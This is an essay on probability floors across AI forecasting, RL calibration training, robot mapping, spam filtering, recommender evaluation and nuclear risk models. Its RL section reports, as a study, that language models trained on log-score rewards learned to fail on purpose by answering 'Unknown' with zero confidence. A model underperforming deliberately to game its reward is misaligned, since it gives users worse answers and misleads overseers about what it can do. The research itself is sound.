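A forecaster who wants to finish first in a contest with a single prize may need to take bigger risks than one who wants the best expected score. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* cites a 2021 paper by Nuño Sempere and Alex Lawsen showing that such contests reward extreme bets even when the outcomes are unrelated to one another. The winner of a 2022 contest said he chose his answers to maximise his chance of winning rather than the accuracy of each one. He also preferred predictions that few of his rivals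 shared.

Suppose two forecasters agree on everything except 20 unrelated questions, each of which has a 98% chance of resolving to yes. The honest forecaster reports 98% on each, and the bolder one reports 99.9%. There is a 67% chance that all 20 resolve to yes, in which case the bolder forecaster wins by 0.38 nats. If even one resolves to no, the bolder forecaster loses by at least 2.6 nats. The honest forecaster's expected score is better by 0.82 nats, but the honest forecaster still loses about two times out of three.

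A 1% floor would limit the bolder forecaster to 99%. That forecaster's chance of winning would still be 67%, because 99% also beats 98% whenever every question resolves to yes. But the expected loss from exaggerating would fall from 0.82 nats to 0.08. In this example, the floor makes the forecasts much less inaccurate but doesn't change the incentive to exaggerate. A 5% floor would remove the incentive by forcing both forecasters to report 95%, which would also remove any difference between their forecasts.

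Bets on a shared cause are harder to limit. The *Pitfalls* paper describes a hidden coin toss that makes a long series of other coins land heads either two thirds or one third of the time. An honest forecaster gives 50% for each coin and loses 0.69 nats per toss. A rival who always says 67% loses an average of 0.64 if the coins favor heads and 0.87 if they favor tails, and a second rival who always says 33% has the reverse losses. The honest forecaster does best on average, but in a long series one of the two rivals almost always wins. A reasonable floor would not prevent this, because it would not affect forecasts of 33% or 67%.

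In a real tournament, the hidden toss might be a presidential election that affects dozens of policy questions. A bot that treats one candidate's victory as certain has a good chance of either an outstanding season or a terrible one. According to the paper, it is unclear whether language models use such strategies, partly because their answers to related questions are not very consistent.

A leaderboard can favor overconfident bots even if no developer exaggerates deliberately. If developers enter many bots, users who pick the one at the top will tend to get one whose overconfident forecasts happened to be right. The paper recommends testing over several separate periods and moving the forecast date each time, so that one election can't determine all the results.

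### Training language models on a scoring rule

Developers usually use reinforcement learning to train language models to reason, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. This rewards a lucky guess as much as knowledge, and tends to make models overconfident. Several research groups have therefore added a scoring rule to the reward. The model answers a question and states its confidence, and its reward depends on both that confidence and whether the answer is right.

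*Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) describes RLCR, a method that gave a 7-billion-parameter model the usual reward minus the Brier score, without any clipping. If the model has a chance p of being right and reports p, its expected reward is p − p(1 − p) = p². The reward therefore favours both honest confidence and better answers.

On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several passages, the calibration error was 0.37 after ordinary training and 0.03 after RLCR. Accuracy was about the same, at 63.0% and 62.1%. On six other sets of questions, the calibration error was 0.46 after ordinary training and 0.21 after RLCR, which is still large. *RL-ARC* (2026) also subtracts the Brier score, and uses the confidence the model states in both its reasoning and its answer.

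The log score doesn't work as well as the Brier score in this role. Under the log score, a model that has a 50% chance of being right gets an expected reward of 0.5 − 0.69, or −0.19. If it deliberately gives a wrong answer and states zero confidence, it gets 0. Failing on purpose is the better policy whenever the chance of success is below about 65%.

*On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models learn to do this. The table shows the accuracy of a 3-billion-parameter model after training with various rewards. The HotpotQA questions come from a modified version that omits two of the source passages, and DeepMath is a set of math problems.

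| Reward | HotpotQA, easy | HotpotQA, hard | DeepMath, easy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 21.0% | 53.1% |
| Log score only | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Correctness and log score | 20.2% | 2.0% | 0.0% |
| Correctness and 0.19 × log score | 62.7% | 20.9% | 53.3% |
| Correctness and Brier score | 63.2% | 20.3% | 51.1% |
| Correctness and 2 × Brier score | 53.0% | 9.6% | 0.0% |

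Under the harmful rewards, the model sometimes answered "Unknown" with zero confidence. It did this most often on hard questions, as the theory predicts. The doubled Brier score was also harmful, even though it is bounded, because failing on purpose has a higher expected reward than trying when the chance of success is below 50%. A finite penalty doesn't prevent this if calibration counts for too much relative to correctness.

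A floor has a different purpose here from the ones in earlier sections, because it can stop a model from profiting by failing. If the log score has weight k and stated confidence can't go below f, trying to be right always pays as long as

k · ln((1 − f)/f) ≤ 1.

Tan and colleagues used a weight of 1/ln 202, or about 0.19, and suggested clipping confidence to between 1/203 and 202/203, roughly 0.5% and 99.5%. The idea resembles a "truncated logarithmic scoring system" from 1966. By the same formula, a 1% floor would allow a weight of up to 0.22, and a log score with full weight would need a floor of 27%.

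*Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2025) avoided the problem in another way. The model wrote its answer first, and training rewarded only the confidence it then stated, so it couldn't improve its score by changing the answer. The reward was the log score, with confidence clipped slightly short of 0 and 1. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, the calibration error of an 8-billion-parameter model fell from 0.35 to 0.02, while accuracy stayed at 63%. The model had mostly given confidences of 8 or more out of 10 before training, but used much more of the scale afterward.

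The improvement carried over to medical exam questions, where the error fell from 0.45 to 0.11, but not to a set of common-sense questions, where the error went from 0.28 to 0.29.

The clipping level affects what a confidence of 10 out of 10 means. The next step down is 9, so a model has to choose between reporting 90% and near-certainty. If the reward clips confidence at 99%, reporting 10 has a higher expected reward than reporting 9 once the chance of being right exceeds 96%. If it clips at 99.9999%, that threshold rises to 99.1%.

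A scale of whole percentages also forces a model to choose between 0% and 1% when the true probability is, for example, 0.3%. Under the Brier score it should report 0%, because that score favours the nearer value. Under an unclipped log score it should report 1%, because reporting 0% risks an infinite penalty. The log score and the percentage scale together therefore create a 1% floor, even if no minimum is set explicitly.

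Tan and colleagues also show that proper scores can push confidence in different directions when training is imperfect. All of them favour an honest report, but some penalise a report that is ten points too high more than one that is ten points too low. In most of their experiments, models trained with such scores were less overconfident. One of these scores infinitely penalises claiming certainty and being wrong. Models trained with it were well calibrated on one set of mathematics problems, but their accuracy on the easy DeepMath questions was only 33%, against 53% with the correctness reward alone. The score gives no incentive to fail on purpose, so the lower accuracy probably came from the training process.

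These experiments tested models with at most 9 billion parameters on questions with known answers. Forecasting future events removes the incentive to fail deliberately, because a model that gives a probability for a fixed question can't make its forecast right by changing the event. Developers could therefore train a forecaster on a log or Brier score alone.

Errors in the recorded outcomes used for training can still create a floor. If 2% of outcomes are wrong at random, a model that learns the best policy will report A(p), which never goes below 2%, so adding a 1% clip afterward would have no effect.

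Leaked information can instead encourage overconfidence. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* points out that a model trained on who won an election can use the answer when it later trains on questions about the primaries. The model would then earn high rewards for high confidence, but it would have no such information about real future events. Sorting the training questions by date prevents this leak, but the model then practises only on events that come soon after the ones it has just learned about.

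## Limits on probabilities in robot maps and spam filters

A robot's mapping software uses each probability as the starting point for its next calculation, whereas people usually read a forecast once. A limit on the probabilities therefore also affects later results, and it can improve the robot's decisions even if it makes the probabilities less accurate.

### A door that closes after 100 readings

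*OctoMap* (Hornung, Wurm and colleagues, 2013) describes a program that divides space into small cubes and stores the log-odds that something occupies each one. Each cube starts at zero, which means a 50% probability. The program adds 0.85 when a laser beam ends inside the cube and subtracts 0.4 when a beam passes through it. The total can't go below −2 or above 3.5, so the probability stays between about 12% and 97%.

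Suppose a robot scans an open doorway 100 times, and then someone closes the door. Without a limit, the log-odds that a cube in the doorway is occupied would have fallen to −40, a probability of about four in a billion billion. The robot would need 48 readings of the closed door to raise the log-odds above zero, where it starts treating the cube as occupied. With the limit, the log-odds stop at −2 after five readings of the open doorway, and three readings of the closed door raise them to 0.55.

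In the other direction, a cube at the upper limit takes nine empty readings to clear. Without the limit, a cube with 100 readings of an obstacle would take 213 empty readings. The map adds obstacles faster than it removes them, which suits a robot that has to avoid collisions. Hornung and colleagues chose the limits by experiment, for places that change only occasionally, and credit the idea to a 2007 paper led by Manuel Yguel.

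The limit helps because adding log-odds assumes that the cube never changes. If a cube has a chance ε of switching between empty and occupied from one reading to the next, Bayes' theorem requires replacing p with (1 − 2ε)p + ε before each reading. This is the formula for A(p) from the previous section, with changes in the cube in place of errors in the record.

For repeated empty readings to settle at 12% under this rule, a cube would need about a 6% chance of switching between one reading and the next. Most doorways change far less often, so 12% is much too high an estimate. But a robot with a 50% decision threshold makes the same decision at 12% as at one in a million, so the limit changes only how soon new readings can reverse that decision.

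Tighter limits also make the map more sensitive to false readings. If one reading in 100 wrongly reports an obstacle, and the errors are independent, the chance of three false readings in a row is one in a million. With limits of 40% and 60%, the narrowest range that Hornung and colleagues tried, a single false reading would move a cube from the lower limit to the upper one.

### Memory saved and accuracy lost

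OctoMap's limits also save memory. The program stores the map as a tree in which each large cube divides into eight smaller ones, and it can merge the eight if they all have the same value. Sensor noise would otherwise give neighbouring cubes slightly different log-odds, so they would rarely match, but the limits make well-scanned cubes in open space all end up at exactly −2. If a later reading contradicts a merged cube, the program splits it again.

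Merging shrank a map of a university corridor in Freiburg by 43%, from 73.6 to 41.6 megabytes. It shrank a map of the Freiburg campus made of 10-centimetre cubes by only 21%.

Hornung and colleagues measure the lost information as the extra log penalty expected from the map with limits if the map without limits were right. This is 0.127 nats for a cube that is certainly empty and 0.030 nats for one that is certainly occupied. The measure counts every departure from the map without limits as a loss, even where that map was overconfident. The researchers also tested maps with limits against scans they had left out when building them, and 95.8% to 98.5% of cubes matched, but they give no such figures for maps without limits.

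A simulation offers better evidence on accuracy. Berlenko and Krinkin (2026), in *Equivalence and Divergence of Bayesian Log-Odds and Dempster's Combination Rule*, compared adding log-odds with using Dempster's rule to combine readings in simulated rooms with moving obstacles. They tried log-odds limits of 5, 10 and 20 in each direction, and no limit. At every setting, the log-odds maps classified 0.13 percentage points more cells correctly. Dempster's rule did not use these limits, so the constant gap suggests that they hardly affected accuracy. The cutoff for classifying a cell was 50%, far from any of the limits.

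The experiment's loosest finite limits allow probabilities much closer to certainty than OctoMap's do, and even a limit of 5 corresponds to a floor of 0.7%. The experiment therefore doesn't show that a 12% floor is harmless.

### Limits in current software

Mapping software still uses such limits. The documentation for MRPT, a robotics programming library, lists OctoMap's original values as defaults. Google's Cartographer uses limits of 10% and 90%, according to *Program Listing for File probability_values.h* from ROS, a widely used collection of robotics software. Berlenko and Krinkin describe a log-odds limit of 10 as a common default, which allows probabilities down to about one in 22,000.

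In *Memory-Efficient Boundary Map for Large-Scale Occupancy Grid Mapping*, Tang, Ren and colleagues (2026) use probability limits of 5% and 97% so that the map can respond quickly when objects move. They also tested D-Map, a program that never changes a cell back to free after marking it occupied. D-Map makes the mistake Cromwell's rule warns against, because later evidence can't correct a cell wrongly marked occupied.

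In one test, a small drone stirred up dust along an outdoor trail, and D-Map recorded some of the dust as permanent obstacles. Its map agreed with OctoMap's on 71% to 85% of cells, depending on the resolution, while the map by Tang and colleagues agreed on more than 99%. Measuring agreement with OctoMap favours methods that update probabilities the same way, and some of D-Map's disagreement came from its different way of processing scans.

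Even with limits on log-odds, a robot's map can still be too slow to clear old obstacles. *Memory-Aware Multi-Sensor Perception for Efficient and Safe Navigation in Dynamic Environments* (2026) describes a robot that limits its log-odds but also tracks moving obstacles. When an obstacle leaves a group of cells, the software immediately resets them to the lower limit. Cells around static obstacles keep their accumulated evidence, so the robot can clear a passing person from its map without discarding old evidence faster everywhere.

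### Graham's spam filter

A spam filter combines evidence from many words at once. Graham (2002), in *A Plan for Spam*, counted how often each word appeared in about 4,000 spam messages and 4,000 legitimate ones, and used the counts to estimate the probability that an email containing the word was spam. He kept these probabilities between 1% and 99%. For each new email, the filter took the 15 words with probabilities farthest from 50% and calculated

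P(spam) = Πpᵢ / (Πpᵢ + Π(1 − pᵢ)),

where Π means multiplying over the 15 words. This is the same as adding their log-odds.

Graham needed the limits for words that appeared in only one of the two collections, and he chose the values by trial and error. Without limits, a word seen only in spam would have a spam probability of 100%. One such word would make the filter classify an email as spam, unless the email also contained a word seen only in legitimate mail, in which case the formula would give 0/0. With the limits, a word at 99% and a word at 1% cancel out.

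The limits can determine whether the filter catches a message. One of Graham's examples is a spam email with three words at the 99% limit ("madam", "promotion" and "republic") and several fairly innocent words, such as "shortest" at 5%. The formula gives the email 90.3%, barely above his 90% threshold for spam. If he had set the limits at 2% and 98%, the same email would have scored 53% and reached his inbox.

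### Evidence counted more than once

Adding log-odds also assumes that errors in different pieces of evidence are independent. Suppose that "sir" and "madam" each favour spam by ten to one, but appear only in the phrase "Dear Sir or Madam". The second word then adds no evidence. If the starting probability of spam is 50%, the correct odds are ten to one, or 91%, but the filter multiplies the two ratios and gets 100 to one, or 99%.

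The false certainty becomes extreme when the filter combines more words. In another of Graham's examples, all 15 words had a spam probability of 99%, so the formula put the chance that the email was legitimate at about one in 10³⁰. No collection of 4,000 messages could justify that figure. The filter could still sort emails well, because an exaggerated probability can be on the correct side of the threshold. Graham noticed that few emails scored in the middle of the range, so the exact threshold hardly mattered.

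The size of the exaggeration depends on how closely the errors are related. If the errors in n readings follow a bell curve, and every pair has the same correlation ρ, adding the log-odds makes the total too large by a factor of

1 + (n − 1)ρ.

For 15 readings with a correlation of 0.3, the factor is 5.2, so the readings carry less information than three independent ones. In the pooling formula used to explain extremizing, adding log-odds is equivalent to setting d to 15, when it should be about 2.9. Dividing the total by 5.2, which is a form of shrinking, would correct this exactly. Analysts of nuclear plants have a similar problem when one human error makes another more likely.

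Robots often collect repeated evidence too. A robot in front of a glass door may record 100 beams that all pass through the glass, and count each as more evidence that the way is clear. With OctoMap's limit, the robot can still make this mistake, but three readings from a sensor that detects the glass are enough to correct it.

Some systems limit repeated evidence before adding it. *Odometry-Aided Real-Time Mapping for Underwater Robots Using Forward-Looking Sonar* (2026) describes a map that counts at most one echo per cell in each sonar frame, so repeated echoes within a frame can't inflate the total. The map treats different frames as roughly independent and also sets an upper limit on the total. OctoMap's upper limit helps it remove old obstacles, but this one can't do that because the map never subtracts evidence.

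### Limits on inputs and on the final answer

Graham's limits apply to each word, so no single word can overrule all the others, but the final probability can still get extremely close to 0% or 100%. Capping the final probability instead would raise the figure of one in 10³⁰ to 1%. However, one word with a probability of 100% could still send a legitimate email to the spam folder, because the capped score of 99% would be above the threshold.

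OctoMap limits the running total, which is both the current estimate and the starting point for the next one, so the order of the readings matters. After 100 empty readings followed by three of an obstacle, the map shows an obstacle, but if the order is reversed, it shows empty space. This is useful for something like a door, because the latest readings describe its current state. It would make little sense in a spam filter, where the result would depend on whether the suspicious words came at the beginning or the end.

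The same choice arises when an AI forecaster combines several runs of a model. Suppose nine runs give 10% and a tenth, which has misread the question, gives one in a million. Averaging the log-odds gives 3.4%. A 1% floor on the combined forecast would leave it at 3.4%, while a 1% floor on each run would raise it to 8.0%, much closer to the other nine runs. But a floor on each run would weaken the tenth run just as much if it had found decisive evidence that the others missed. Murphy's forecasting agent, described earlier, limits each run in this way before pooling.

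### A floor on a divisor

Companies that run recommendation systems sometimes put a floor on probabilities that they know exactly. They do this when they use records from an old system to estimate how a new one would perform, without a slow and costly live trial. For each recommendation, the records show which item the old system chose, how likely it was to choose that item, and whether the user clicked.

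The standard method gives more weight to items that the new system would show more often. If the old system showed an item with probability p and the new one would show it with probability π, each click counts π/p times. *Non-Stationary Off-Policy Optimization* (2020) gives the version with a cap, which uses the weight

min(M, π/p).

If the new system would always show the item, capping the weight at M is the same as putting a floor of 1/M on p. *Unbiased Recommender Learning from Missing-Not-At-Random Implicit Feedback* (2019) puts the floor directly on the probability.

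Suppose the old system showed a film 1% of the time, the new one would always show it, and 5% of the people who see it click. Each recorded click on the film then counts 100 times. In 1,000 recommendations, the film appears about ten times. There is a 61% chance that nobody clicks, which makes the new system's estimated click rate 0%, while a single click makes it 10%. Raising the 1% probability to a floor of 2% reduces the weight of each click to 50. This halves the random variation in the estimate but also lowers its average from 5% to 2.5%.

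| Recommendations recorded | Typical error without a floor | Typical error with a 2% floor |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 7.1 points | 4.3 points |
| 10,000 | 2.2 points | 2.7 points |
| 100,000 | 0.7 points | 2.5 points |

The typical error here is the root mean square error, which includes both random variation and bias, in percentage points. The floor helps with 1,000 records and does harm with 10,000 or more, because extra data reduces the random variation but not the bias. As with Laplace smoothing, a sensible floor would fall as the data accumulates. (For a single film, one could simply divide its clicks by its appearances. Weights are useful when the new system would choose different items for different users.)

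*Double Clipping* (2023) notes that the bias from capping is always pessimistic. A capped estimate can therefore make a good new system look worse than the old one, especially if the new system often recommends items the old one rarely showed. Without a cap, estimates can be absurdly high. *Offline Evaluation of Reward-Optimizing Recommender Systems* (2022) gives an example where dividing by a probability of 1% produces an estimated click rate of 10,000%.

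Sometimes no cap works well. *Offline A/B testing for Recommender Systems* (2018) looked for a cap that would make a 1% improvement detectable in a production system. Keeping the random variation small enough required a cap below 100, but guaranteeing a small enough bias required one above 10²³. The researchers therefore designed estimators that model the bias from capping. Another approach combines the weights with a model that predicts the reward, which can reduce the variation without adding bias. *Meta Off-Policy Estimation* (2025) describes this approach as "doubly robust".

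## Minimum human-error probabilities in nuclear risk models

Engineers who estimate the risk of a nuclear accident have used floors for more than 20 years and still disagree about them. Their models multiply the probabilities of several failures, and the result can be implausibly small. Many analysts therefore set a minimum on the probability of operator error, typically between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million.

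A plant's risk model starts with events that disturb the reactor, such as a loss of outside power. It then lists the combinations of further failures that would damage the core. Engineers call each combination a cut set, and calculate its frequency as

frequency of the initial event × P(first failure) × P(second failure) × …

where each probability assumes that the earlier failures have already happened. Adding up the cut sets gives an estimate of how often the core would be damaged. For one Westinghouse reactor, the total is about 3.2 in 100,000 per year. The software discards cut sets below a cutoff, such as 1 in 100 billion per year, because a full model would contain too many to handle.

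Nuclear risk models include both equipment failures, such as a pump that doesn't start, and operator errors, such as failing to start the pump. Plants have long records of pump failures but very little data on how crews behave in severe accidents. Analysts therefore estimate the probability of operator error from simulator exercises, models of human performance and expert judgment.

### Three errors at once

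Suppose an event happens once every ten years and damages the core only if the operators then make three errors. If each error has a probability of 1 in 1,000 and the errors are independent, the probability of all three is 1 in a billion. The cut set then has a frequency of 1 in 10 billion per year. A floor of 1 in 100,000 on the combined probability raises both numbers 10,000-fold, so the frequency becomes 1 in a million per year.

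The original figure is hard to believe because the same people make all three decisions, often using the same instruments and procedures. If there is even a 1 in a million chance that something causes all three errors, the combined probability is about 1,000 times higher than the original figure. A spam filter that treats related words as independent evidence makes a similar mistake, and so would an AI forecaster that split an event into several necessary steps and multiplied their probabilities without considering what the steps had in common.

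Hamza points out in *Causal Framework for Modeling Dependencies of Human Failure Events* that even WASH-1400, the first US reactor safety study, did not treat operator errors as independent.

The usual remedy is to raise the probability of each later error, given that the earlier ones have happened. Many US plants do this with software from the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI). The analyst answers questions such as whether the same crew performs both actions, whether both depend on the same signal, and how close together they are. The answers determine a level of dependence, and each level has a standard probability. EPRI's *Establishing Minimum Acceptable Values for Probabilities of Human Failure Events* (2010) gives the approximate values in the second column below. The other columns apply them to the three errors.

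| Dependence between errors | Probability of each later error | Probability of all three | Effect of a floor of 1 in 100,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.1% | 1 in a billion | 10,000 times higher |
| Low | 5% | 1 in 400,000 | 4 times higher |
| Moderate | 15% | 1 in 44,000 | None |
| High | 50% | 1 in 4,000 | None |
| Complete | 100% | 1 in 1,000 | None |

The floor has a large effect only if the analyst has decided that the errors are unrelated, so it mainly protects against that decision being wrong. This protection is useful because the standard probabilities come from a 1983 handbook, and EPRI calls their basis "obscure".

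The floor becomes a problem when a model contains many such combinations. A hundred cut sets like the one above would have a total frequency of 1 in 100 million per year without the floor and 1 in 10,000 per year with it. The higher figure is about three times the entire core-damage frequency calculated for the Westinghouse reactor.

### A heart attack in the control room

The best-known floor comes from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). Its guidance document NUREG-1792, *Good Practices for Implementing Human Reliability Analysis (HRA)* (Kolaczkowski, Forester and colleagues, 2005), suggests that the combined probability of all operator errors in a cut set should not fall below about 1 in 100,000. Its stated reason is that analysts would find it hard to rule out shared causes that their models usually omit, "even a heart attack".

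The NRC guidance allows lower values if the analyst can justify them, and notes that some combinations may need higher ones. It also explains that if an analyst multiplies several error probabilities without checking for dependence, the product can be so small that the cut set falls below the software's cutoff and disappears from the results. Reviewers would then not see that the plant's safety depended on operators avoiding those errors.

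The guidance also cites the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. New information and different staff are the usual reasons for treating a later error as independent of earlier ones, but in that accident a path through a relief valve stayed open for a long time despite new signs of the problem and a change of staff.

*Use of Minimum Bounds for Joint Human Error Probabilities in PRA* (Presley, Parry and colleagues, 2016) gives more evidence that shared causes are common. It cites a review of 35 events at nuclear plants, most of which involved 6 to 12 small failures that mattered only in combination. In one event, a worker bumped into a circuit breaker and cut the power to some instruments while the crew was already dealing with another problem. Such distractions can arrive faster than a crew can handle them, and every later action then suffers. Risk models leave out most of these distractions,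 along with poor maintenance, bad communication and errors in procedures.

These examples are a good argument for allowing for unknown causes, but neither they nor the heart attack shows that the allowance should be 1 in 100,000. A guideline for SPAR-H, another method of estimating operator error, later supported the same minimum with a cardiac death rate of 1 in a million per hour for men in their 40s and 50s, which comes to 1 in 100,000 over ten hours. But that rate implies that nearly 0.9% of such men die of heart problems each year, which is several times too high. A control room also has several operators, and if one died, the others might still be able to do their jobs.

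Presley and colleagues think the number may have been intended as a trigger for analysts who got a lower result to look again for something they had missed. Many people have treated it as an absolute limit instead. In a letter about a safety finding at one plant, the NRC itself wrote that its guidance "limits the combination of human error probabilities".

### A placeholder without evidence

In its 2010 report, EPRI describes a minimum as a placeholder for causes of failure that nobody has thought of. It reviews the minimums then in use and concludes that "none is grounded on objective evidence".

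Two of the six utilities that EPRI surveyed used no minimum of any kind, although one of them reviewed very low combined values for plausibility. Among the utilities that set a minimum for combinations of errors, the values ranged from 1 in 100,000 down to 1 in 2 million.

Floors on single errors rarely had any effect. One utility had calculated probabilities for 253 operator errors at its plants, and a minimum of 1 in 100,000 changed only three of them. Standard methods seldom give such low values for a single error. Floors are more likely to affect combinations of errors, because multiplying almost any set of probabilities can give a tiny result.

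EPRI proposed a set of minimums that depend on the situation.

| Situation | Proposed minimum |
| --- | --- |
| One simple action, with time pressure or possible distractions | 1 in 10,000 |
| One simple, well-practised action, with plenty of time and few distractions | 1 in 100,000 |
| The same, with a very long time and many signs that action is needed | 1 in a million |
| Several actions with low dependence | 1 in 100,000 |
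| Several actions with very low dependence | 1 in a million |
| Several independent actions | None |

The failed actions count as independent only if they serve different safety functions, happen at different times, and are separated by something the crew did right. That success suggests the operators have recovered from their initial confusion. Low and very low dependence differ in whether an alarm alerts the crew that the second action is needed. A plant can therefore lower its minimum tenfold by installing such an alarm, whereas a single fixed floor would stay the same.

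The minimum values are still judgments. EPRI set the minimum for a simple action under time pressure a little below the typical probability of equipment failure, so that unexplained human error would not overwhelm the risk from hardware. This keeps the minimum from distorting the results much, but it does not measure how often operators fail from unknown causes.

Researchers later tried to derive a minimum from data. They observed crews for 2,362 minutes in 107 simulated emergencies between 2017 and 2019 and looked for harmful actions that the procedures did not call for. They found two. In one, the crew wrongly stopped a pump that was injecting emergency cooling water. In the other, the crew opened a valve connected to a damaged steam generator.

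From these two mistakes, they estimated a normal rate of 0.00044 per minute, rising 26-fold when an inexperienced crew faced conflicting goals. They then allowed for the chance that somebody would correct the mistake. If more than eight hours were available, they assumed a 50% chance that the crew would miss it, a 5% chance that a technical adviser would miss it, and a 3.4% chance that the next shift would miss it. For a task that takes 30 minutes, the minimum is

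0.00044 × 0.5 × 0.05 × 0.0344 × 30 ≈ 0.0000113,

or about 1 in 88,000.

This is very close to the traditional 1 in 100,000, but the agreement means very little. The rates imply that the normal figure is based on one mistake in about 2,270 minutes, and the higher figure on the other mistake in about 88 minutes. With a single event, the 95% confidence interval for the normal rate runs from about one fortieth to 5.6 times the estimate. That uncertainty alone would put the minimum anywhere from 1 in 3.5 million to 1 in 16,000.

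The allowance for corrections reduces the rate by a factor of more than 1,000. One of the two simulator mistakes was corrected, but two of the allowance's three parts come from the same 1983 rules. The researchers acknowledged that the rules lack an empirical basis and that their own data were too sparse for a firm conclusion. They also assumed that every uncorrected mistake would make the required action fail, which is probably too pessimistic. The result also depends heavily on the time available. With 30 minutes to eight hours, the same calculation gives about 1 in 3,000.

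### Small risks at the top of the list

Plants use risk models to decide what to fix as well as to estimate the total risk. Managers use the order of the cut sets to choose which equipment to improve and which emergencies to practise, and a floor on human-error probabilities can completely change that order.

Suppose accident A begins with an event that happens once a century and needs one operator error with a probability of 1 in 10,000. Accident B begins with an event that happens every two years and needs three independent errors, each with a probability of 1 in 1,000. The estimated frequency is 1 in a million per year for A and 1 in 2 billion per year for B, so A is 2,000 times as frequent. With a floor of 1 in 100,000 on the combined probability of the operator errors, B rises to 5 in a million per year, five times the frequency of A. A training department that followed the new ranking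 would prioritize B.

The training department would also have trouble deciding what to teach. The floor represents causes that nobody has identified, so staff can't use it to find a better procedure or a clearer alarm. Presley and colleagues add that a floor makes different accidents look equally well defended, because a scenario in which the crew has two or three chances to recover can get the same probability as one with four or five.

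EPRI illustrates the problem of exaggerated operator-error probabilities with the task of cooling the suppression pool, a large body of water in a boiling water reactor. If the reactor loses its main condenser, which normally removes heat, the heat goes into the pool. The crew must eventually start cooling the pool, but in many scenarios it has tens of hours to do so. The task is straightforward, operators train for it, and other staff are available to help and catch mistakes.

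Analysts typically calculate a 1 in 100,000 probability that the crew will fail to start cooling the pool. Because the plant has several different ways to cool the pool, equipment failures contribute little, and the crew's failure can account for a significant part of the total core-damage frequency. EPRI argues that the crew's failure should not be an important contributor, and that the result offers little insight into how to make the plant safer.

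The high value in this example comes from the ordinary method of calculation, not from a floor, but a floor of 1 in 100,000 would prevent an analyst from correcting it. At one of the plants in EPRI's survey, pool cooling was the only operator action with a calculated probability below 1 in 100,000, so the floor would have raised a number that EPRI already considers too high. EPRI's proposal would allow 1 in a million, or a written explanation of why the risk is negligible.

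A floor on human-error probabilities affects the calculated risk more at safer plants. Some European plants have an additional set of safety systems in a protected bunker, which makes most accident sequences extremely unlikely. EPRI expects minimum values to be among the largest contributors to the calculated risk at these plants.

A floor can also affect how regulators treat a plant. The NRC grades inspection findings by colour, with green for very low risk and white for the next level up. According to EPRI, a minimum of 1 in 100,000 has turned findings white that would otherwise have been green, especially for events during shutdowns, when safety often depends on the operators. Presley and colleagues note that the usual minimums of 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a million have no particular technical basis but coincide with common decision thresholds. A floor at the threshold can therefore determine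 the decision regardless of the plant's details.

A floor can also make calculations take much longer. A cut set at 1 in a trillion per year would normally fall below the cutoff, but a floor that raises its frequency 10,000-fold keeps it in the calculation. In some models, this happens to a great many cut sets, even if the total risk hardly changes.

Using a minimum as a default value, in place of a detailed analysis, can lower a risk estimate as well as raise it. In a test on the Westinghouse reactor's model, analysts gave every combination of errors that contributed little to the risk the same probability of 1 in a million. The main calculation took between a third and a half of the original time, and the core-damage frequency fell by about 3% because some of the replaced values had been higher than 1 in a million.

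Presley and colleagues recommend leaving the floor out of the main model and using it as a test. The analyst calculates the risk without a floor, then again with a minimum of 1 in 100,000 or 1 in a million. If the decision stays the same, the analyst records the result and stops. If the decision changes, the analyst identifies the accidents responsible and describes how each would unfold, including what could make the crew fail repeatedly and what would help it recover. The decision-makers then judge whether the higher risk estimate is credible.

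EPRI's 2010 report suggests starting with the decision and calculating how likely a shared cause of operator failure would have to be to change it. Suppose a plant change is acceptable as long as the frequency of a certain accident stays below 1 in a million per year, and the event that starts the accident happens once every ten years. The shared cause would then affect the decision only if its probability were above 1 in 100,000. The analyst can look for reasons to believe or reject that value, which is easier than choosing one minimum to cover every possible use.

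### Adding a residual probability

MERMOS, a method from the French electricity company EDF, adds an allowance for unknown causes instead of imposing a minimum. The analyst describes the ways in which the operators could fail, adds up their probabilities, and then adds a residual probability for the scenarios that nobody has imagined:

P(failure) = Σ P(identified failure scenarios) + P(residual).

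The residual is usually between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000. It corresponds to the second term in the model-error formula that Ord and colleagues used, which is the contribution from cases where the argument is flawed.

Applying a hard minimum and adding a residual of the same size give probabilities that differ by at most a factor of two, because the sum of two probabilities is at most twice the larger one. But the two methods respond differently to improvements. In the table below, the minimum and the residual are both 10 in a million.

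| Probability from identified causes | With a hard minimum | With an added residual |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.001 in a million | 10 in a million | 10.001 in a million |
| 2 in a million | 10 in a million | 12 in a million |
| 8 in a million | 10 in a million | 18 in a million |
| 1,000 in a million | 1,000 in a million | 1,010 in a million |

If a plant rewrites a confusing procedure and reduces the identified risk from 8 in a million to 2 in a million, a hard minimum of 10 in a million hides the improvement, because the reported risk is 10 in a million both before and after. If the model instead adds a residual of 10 in a million for unknown causes, the total falls from 18 to 12 in a million. The residual also keeps known and unknown causes separate, so a reader can see how much of the estimate is an allowance for ignorance. With a hard minimum, a reader can't tell whether a result of 10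 in a million is a careful estimate or the minimum substituted for a lower one.

I think the residual is the better choice for these reasons, but its value is no easier to determine. A residual of 1 in 100,000 has no more evidence behind it than a minimum of 1 in 100,000, and it can dominate the result in the same way when the identified risk is very small.

Adding a residual separately to every combination would also count one cause more than once, as in the sum of a hundred cut sets. In an example from Presley and colleagues, two cut sets begin with the same event and differ in only one operator error. Each gets a floor of 1 in 100,000 because an operator might have a heart attack. The software adds the floors and gets 2 in 100,000, but one heart attack would cause both combinations of errors, so the right total is still 1 in 100,000.

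The solution is to put the unknown cause into the model as a single event that can make any of the actions fail. Call this event U. Each error E then becomes "E or U", and by the rules of logic

(E₁ or U) and (E₂ or U) and (E₃ or U) = (E₁ and E₂ and E₃) or U.

The unknown cause now appears only once across all the combinations of errors that follow the same initial event, however many errors each combination contains. For the hundred cut sets described earlier, the combined probability of operator failure is about 1.01 in 100,000, instead of 1 in 1,000 with a hundred separate floors. If the initial event happens once every ten years, core damage has a frequency of about 1 in a million per year instead of 1 in 10,000.

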